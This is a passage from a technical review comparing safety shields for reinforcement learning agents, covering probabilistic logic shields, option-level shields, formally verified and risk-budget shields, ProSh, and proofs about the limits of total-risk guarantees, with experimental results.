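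Ascari and colleagues' version is much simpler. The start and goal never change, and the shield program contains the rules. The agent observes only its coordinates and whether it is school time, and its four options take it to the next junction to the left, right, up or down. Half the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and a violation ends the episode.

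The large map has 43 × 43 cells, eight pedestrians and a military zone that blocks the direct route even outside school time. Going around the zone takes at least 78 moves, compared with 40 for the direct route. The stochastic map, where the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, has 23 × 23 cells and three pedestrians.

There are five baselines, all based on PPO. Two choose single moves, one with no shield and one with the one-step probabilistic logic shield. The other three choose options: one has no safety mechanism, one loses reward for violations, and one uses the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training. Ascari and colleagues trained every agent for 500,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. They tested POS with a critic trained beforehand and with one that learned online, alongside the policy. These are the reductions in violations:

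| Map | Baseline | POS, pretrained | POS, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no safety mechanism | Near-zero violations | 87% |
| Large | Options, Lagrangian | Near-zero violations | 83% |
| Stochastic | One-step shield | 98% | 75% |
| Stochastic | Options, reward penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Stochastic | Options, Lagrangian | 99% | 80% |

On the large map, only the two baselines in the table consistently learned to reach the goal. The one-step shield had few violations but never reached it. PPO without a shield failed too, so the shield's short look-ahead may not be the cause. An agent that chooses single moves at random will hardly ever complete a detour of 78 moves, so it rarely earns the reward it learns from. An agent with options covers a whole street with each choice.

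Penalties also made exploration harder. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1 on the large map, and the average return was 0.000 with each.

An agent also doesn't need much foresight to stay safe on the large map. Moves always succeed there, the sensors are perfect and stopping is always possible. If the pedestrians stand still, a check before each individual move would prevent all violations. An agent that chooses options but stops before entering a forbidden cell would have been a useful extra baseline. It might have reached the goal with almost no violations and without a critic.

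The stochastic map is a better test of foresight because stopping can fail there. All the agents learned a nearly optimal route, and POS had far fewer violations than the penalty and Lagrangian agents. Those agents used the same options as POS, so options alone can't explain the improvement. The comparison with the one-step shield is less clear because that agent had no options.

The absolute number of violations on this map was small. In Ascari and colleagues' tuning runs, the Lagrangian agent they selected averaged 77 violations. Together with the percentages, this suggests about 15 for online POS and about 60 for the one-step shield. A successful trip took roughly 30 steps, so half a million steps is perhaps 15,000 trips. On the large map, the selected Lagrangian agent had 773 violations in tuning, which would put online POS at about 130.

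### Violations before and during training

The figures for the pretrained critic almost certainly leave out violations during pretraining. Ascari and colleagues count violations "over the whole run" of 500,000 steps, but don't say whether the run includes pretraining. They trained the tabular critic until its estimates stabilised over a full pass, so the agent presumably tried dangerous options as well as safe ones. The totals are near zero, which would be hard to explain if they included those attempts.

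Leaving them out is reasonable if pretraining takes place in a simulator. Srinivasan and colleagues say explicitly that their agent pretrains where failures are tolerable, and that it has to try unsafe actions there before it moves to a task where failures matter. But they designed their method for a changed task or environment, whereas Ascari and colleagues report results only for the map on which they pretrained the critic. The 98% and 99% reductions therefore don't show whether the critic's estimates would remain useful in a real city that differs from the simulation.

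Some of the violations may also be unnecessary. If the ProbLog program gives the next move a safety of zero, the target y is zero whatever happens afterwards, so the agent could drive up to the forbidden cell, record the zero and stop, although on the stochastic map it would still sometimes fail to stop.

The online results measure safety during learning more fairly because they include the violations from which the critic learned. The critic offers no protection at the start. The tabular version initially gives every option a safety of 0.5, and a shield that rates all options equally leaves the policy unchanged. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports a similar problem with an action-level critic that deliberately overestimates risk. That critic limited failures but did not eliminate them, mainly because the network was inaccurate early in training.

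### Where the look-ahead ends

The critic receives the agent's coordinates and the school-time signal, but no sensor readings. It can learn that a street is usually dangerous during school time, but it can't tell whether the street is blocked on a given day. If the pedestrians moved to another street, the critic's estimates would be wrong until it learned about the change, whereas a one-step shield would immediately detect a pedestrian in the next cell.

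The shield also acts only when the agent chooses an option. If a pedestrian steps into the road halfway along a street, the agent carries on to the junction. Applying the original shield to each move within an option would address this, but would require evaluating the ProbLog program at every step. Ascari and colleagues didn't test the combination.

On the stochastic map, the critic also lacks the agent's previous move, which the agent may be forced to repeat. Turning left at a junction is riskier if the agent was moving towards a pedestrian than if it came from the other side, but the critic gives the same estimate in both cases. That estimate is an average that depends on how often the agent arrives from each direction, so the safety of an option depends on the main policy, although the theory assumes it doesn't.

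The sensors in these experiments are noise-free and the rules contain no probabilities, so each action's safety is either 0 or 1, and an option's safety is the chance of finishing it without breaking a rule. The experiments therefore don't test how well the critic combines uncertain sensor readings, which were the original reason for making the shield probabilistic.

The designer also has to supply the options. Their length determines how far ahead the shield checks for danger, and an agent can still get trapped at the end of one. Suppose a street is perfectly safe but leads to a junction where every onward option is dangerous. Driving down it has a safety of 1, so the shield favours it over a street with a 5% risk that leads somewhere safe. One-step safety has the same problem with single actions. The designer can prevent this by ensuring that every option ends where at least one safe option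 is available, such as a place where the agent can wait, but checking this requires some knowledge of how the environment behaves. Methods that start with a known model can instead calculate the risk over the whole run.

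## How do its promises compare with those of formally verified shields?

A shield with a model of the environment can limit the risk of a whole run in advance. The probabilistic logic shield needs less knowledge of the environment, but its guarantee is weaker and covers only the next few steps.

### Three kinds of promise

Alshiekh and colleagues' shields guarantee absolute safety, meaning that the agent never violates the specification, as long as the environment behaves as the designer's abstraction allows.

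Bounded risk means that the total probability of a violation over a run stays below a limit the designer chooses, such as 1%. The agent may then take small risks, which is useful when no behaviour is perfectly safe.

A probabilistic logic shield guarantees that, in each state, the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy, according to the safety model and within the look-ahead horizon. This guarantee is relative, so it sets no upper limit on the remaining risk. In the driving example, the shield met the guarantee by lowering the estimated chance of a crash at the next step from 41% to 24%.

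Improving the policy's one-step safety in every state can even increase the total risk, although the safety model is exactly right. Suppose an agent chooses between a corridor and a ramp, and its base policy picks each half the time. Entering the corridor carries no risk, but the next step has a 50% chance of a violation whatever the agent does. The ramp has a 10% risk and leads straight to the exit. The base policy's total risk is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%. A one-step shield rates the corridor's safety as 1 and the ramp's as 0.9, so it raises the probability of choosing the corridor to 53%, and the total risk rises to 31%.

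Yang and colleagues end their paper by calling the trained policies "safe-by-construction", which sounds like absolute safety. Their shield provides absolute safety under the same conditions as the convergence proof: the rules are correct and contain no uncertainty, the sensors are perfect, and every reachable state has a safe action that the base policy has some probability of choosing.

Stars1 meets these conditions because the fires don't move and the agent can always stay where it is. With perfect sensors, PLPG had no measurable violations there. But in Pacman, ghosts can surround the agent. The algorithm behind a classical shield checks that the agent will always have a safe action, while the designer of a logic shield has to establish this separately.

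### A risk budget for a known model

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Edwin Hamel-De le Court, Francesco Belardinelli and Alexander Goodall, describes a shield that guarantees bounded risk throughout training. The designer has to know the safety dynamics, the parts of the transition function that affect whether the agent reaches an unsafe state.

The method first computes β(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. In an unsafe state, β is 1. Everywhere else, it satisfies

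β(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) · β(s′)

Value iteration solves this by starting with β = 0 in every safe state and applying the equation repeatedly. If it stops early, the result is too low, which would make the shield too permissive. The method therefore uses interval iteration, which also approaches β from above, and builds the shield from the upper estimate.

The shield then adds a risk budget, q, to the state. This is the highest total probability of a violation that the agent may incur from this point on. At the start of a run, q equals the designer's limit, p. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and a budget for every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed q. No budget may be lower than the shield's estimate of β for that state, because the agent might be unable to stay within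 a lower one.

Suppose a car has a risk budget of 0.05 and takes a road that is clear with probability 0.9 and icy with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable risk is 0.01 if the road is clear and 0.2 if it is icy, so the car needs a budget of at least 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. That leaves 0.021 for faster but riskier driving. The car could reserve all of this for a clear road, raising the budget there from 0.01 to 0.033, or all of it for an icy one, raising the budget there from 0.2 to 0.41.

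The budget can also force the car to mix its actions. If the minimum risk were 0.08 on a shortcut and 0.02 on the main road, the car could take the shortcut at most half the time, because 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05.

The guarantee follows by induction. The budget in an unsafe state must be 1, so the budget is always at least the chance that the agent is already in an unsafe state. If the chance of a violation within n steps is at most the budget in every state, then the chance within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which is at most the current budget q. The total risk from the start is therefore at most p, however badly the agent has learned so far.

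In theory, the shield also reduces reward only a little. If β is exact, the best policy with a budget earns as much as any policy that meets the limit. If β is a close upper estimate, it earns nearly as much, provided that some policy has a total risk strictly below p.

The guarantee applies to each episode, so violations can still add up over many episodes. The largest test was a Pac-Man game with one ghost and a 1% limit on the chance of a collision per episode. Training lasted 500,000 steps, or about 500 episodes if each ran its full 1,000 steps, so the guarantee allows an average of about five collisions. PLPG crashed about 4,550 times in 600,000 steps of Pacman1, even with perfect sensors. The two games aren't identical, but the gap in collisions shows how much an exact model of the ghost's movements can help.

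The six test environments had between 81 and just over 100,000 states, and limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly where they had to find a way around lava on the direct route. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the safety dynamics is a strong assumption.

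### A learned estimate instead of a model

In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) drop the assumption of a known model. Their method, ProSh, instead uses a neural network called the backup critic, which learns to estimate the lowest expected cost that the agent can achieve after each action. Cost is a number that the environment returns at every step, for example 1 whenever a robot enters a hazardous area.

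As before, the agent has a budget. If its proposed policy would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. Ignoring discounting, the share of that action is

λ = (c − x) / (c − c_min)

where c is the estimated cost of the proposed policy, c_min is that of the cheapest action and x is the budget. With costs of 0.08 and 0.02 and a budget of 0.05, the shield uses the cheapest action half the time. It leaves a policy unchanged if the policy is already within its budget, whereas the Leuven shield reweights any policy whose actions differ in estimated safety.

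Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost of the shielded policy is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

if the starting budget x₀ covers the critic's estimate of the unavoidable cost. Here γ is the discount factor for costs, and Δ is the critic's largest error for any action in any state. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the limit, while the budgets in their experiments were only 5 or 10.

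The guarantee therefore depends on Δ, which is hard to check. It includes errors in states that the agent has never visited, and it may be large early in training, when the critic has learned little. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, such as Q-learning with a table and enough exploration, but that much exploration requires trying every action many times, including unsafe ones. The researchers suggest that a future version could adapt its safety margin to the critic's accuracy.

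A limit on expected discounted cost also differs from a limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the run. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 has a discounted cost of only 0.13. A policy whose violations all happened at that step could have a 37% chance of a violation and still meet a cost limit of 0.05.

Without a model, the agent can't set a separate budget for each possible next state. ProSh gives every next state the same surplus over its estimated minimum cost, so in the road example the clear and icy roads would each get an extra 0.021. This may waste budget on states where it adds little reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their method preserves optimality only in deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome.

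The ProSh experiments used six simulated robot tasks with continuous actions and three random seeds. In two tasks where robots run as fast as a speed limit allows, the cost stayed below the cost limit throughout training. In two tasks where robots circle inside a boundary, it stayed below the limit after a few steps. In the other two, where robots navigate around hazards, the average cost was below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. Even an agent that met these cost limits could enter hazards repeatedly, because the limits were well above zero.

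### Can any shield guarantee a limit on total risk?

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, by researchers at Radboud University and Brno University of Technology, defines a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the agent's proposed action probabilities and returns the probabilities to use. The Leuven shield fits this definition. Ideally, a shield would keep every agent's total risk within the limit and never change a policy that already meets it.

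With a limit of zero, a classical shield does both. The researchers prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in some environments. In their example, the limit is 50%, and the environment sends the agent to room A or room B with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and one that certainly leads to a violation.

A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room, whether A or B, has a total risk of 50%, so the shield should leave it unchanged. But a policy that takes it in both rooms has a risk of 100%. When an agent in room A proposes the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done in room B, so it can't distinguish an acceptable policy from an unacceptable one.

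The Imperial College shield avoids this problem because the agent sets its budgets in advance. The agent could assign a budget of 1 to room A and 0 to room B, and would then have to act safely if it reached room B.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that risk can build up under their δ-shields, and the researchers prove that these shields do not guarantee any limit on it. In one example, a run has three stages. The agent can take or avoid a 10% risk in each of the first two, and the third has an unavoidable 10% risk. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky action both times, because each time it raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double. An agent that takes both risks has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. If the limit were 20%, the agent could take either risk but not both, so a shield would have to record whether the agent took the first one.

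A one-step logic shield would hardly help here. If the base policy took the risky action 99% of the time in both stages, the shielded policy would still take it 98.9% of the time, and the total risk would remain at about 27%.

Since no shield can have both properties, the researchers propose several compromises. An optimistic shield tracks how much extra risk the agent has taken and assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It never changes a safe policy, but it would allow the dangerous action in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It always meets the limit, but it would block the dangerous action in both rooms, and in the experiments it allowed no more than a classical shield.

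The most useful compromise starts with a classical shield and goes through recorded decisions one at a time. For each decision, it uses the model to compute the highest total risk that any permitted policy could have if the shield also allowed that decision. If that risk is within the limit, the shield allows the decision from then on. The shield can also collect decisions while it is in use, but it can add them only after the episode ends. Otherwise, it might allow the dangerous action in room A whenever the agent went there, and in room B whenever the agent went there instead, for a total risk of 100%.

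In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit on risk, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 24% without a shield. The classical shield allowed 21% of this agent's decisions. A shield built during operation allowed 54% and had a risk of 16%, while one built from earlier records allowed 66% and had a risk of exactly 20%. For an agent that acted at random, neither of these two shields allowed a larger share of decisions than the classical shield.

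The experiments also show that threshold shields can be too strict or too permissive. Zero risk was achievable in every task, so Jansen and colleagues' original ratio blocked every risky choice. A version based on a difference instead allowed every action in a power-management task, where one agent failed 48% of the time under a limit of 1%.

### The approaches side by side

In this table, "constructed shield" means the kind built from recorded decisions:

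| | Classical shield | Imperial College risk budget | Constructed shield | ProSh | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Possible outcomes of each action | Probabilities of all safety-relevant outcomes | Full transition model | Cost signal and budget | Safety rules and sensors |
| Promise | No violations | Total risk per run within a limit | Total risk per run within a limit | Expected discounted cost close to a budget | At least as safe as the base policy in each state, by the model's estimate |
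| Needed for real safety | Environment stays within the abstraction | Correct model | Correct model | Small critic error everywhere | Estimates that rank actions roughly correctly |
| Size tested | 602 states in the water-tank example | 81 to over 100,000 states | 15 to 87,000 states | Continuous robot tasks | 15 × 15 grids and a racing game |
| Images as shield input | No | No | No | Not tested | Yes, through sensor networks |
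| Sensor noise | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not tested | Tested with sensors over 99% accurate |

A formal shield is the better choice if the designer has an accurate model and the agent always knows its exact state. The designer can then limit the probability of a safety violation to, for example, 1% per run, and this limit covers dangers any number of steps ahead. PLPG's safety coefficient α does not set such a limit.

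Small errors in a model can add up over a run. If the real chance of a violation were 0.1 percentage points higher than the model's at each of 200 steps, a policy that looked perfectly safe would have an 18% chance of at least one violation. The shield also needs the exact positions of the agent and every ghost, even if the policy network reads camera images.

The logic shield can work with a probability for each fact, although the designer has to train its sensors on labelled images first. Its rules are also local, so the same four-sensor program for Stars works for any arrangement of fires, whereas a formal shield would need β recalculated whenever the fires moved.

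### Is the safety model really simpler?

Yang and colleagues say that one of the main advantages of their shield is that it needs a simpler model than the full MDP. But they also say that the safety model must represent the dynamics that matter for safety, and they call PLPG "model-based" in their abstract.

Even a one-step program contains some dynamics. In Stars, the rules assume that moving up takes the agent to the cell above. Ascari and colleagues' program makes this explicit by including a fact for each direction that gives the cell the agent will enter. These facts are a small part of the transition function T. The chance of slipping in Stars2 is also part of T, but the printed program leaves it out.

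Like Jansen and colleagues' shields, the Imperial College shield doesn't need a full MDP. It is fairer to compare what the logic shield needs with the safety dynamics alone, and in that comparison its advantage shrinks as the horizon grows.

Yang and colleagues describe the ghosts' movements in Pacman as unknown, yet their two-step program includes rules for them. The program's worst-case assumption about the ghosts is the same kind of knowledge that Alshiekh and colleagues' abstractions contain. A designer who wanted to use probabilities instead would need the movement frequencies that Jansen and colleagues estimated from observation.

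Ascari and colleagues acknowledge that modelling later steps in the program "would reintroduce the need for knowledge of the environment dynamics". Their option shield avoids that need by learning from experience, but it has no proven limit on total risk, not even one like ProSh's that depends on the critic's error.

Once a designer has written down how everything moves, a formal method may also need less computation. Value iteration goes through all the states once for each extra step, so the work grows in proportion to the horizon. Interval iteration can cover a horizon of any length, and it handled a Pac-Man model with over 100,000 states, whereas a single evaluation of the logic shield's four-step circuit took 27 seconds.

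The logic shield keeps a clear advantage when the agent isn't sure what state it is in. If the sensors give a 60% chance that a ghost is on the left and 40% that it is on the right, a ProbLog program can use those probabilities directly. Value iteration computes a risk for each case, but turning those risks into a guarantee would require a model of what the agent can and can't observe, which is much harder to solve.
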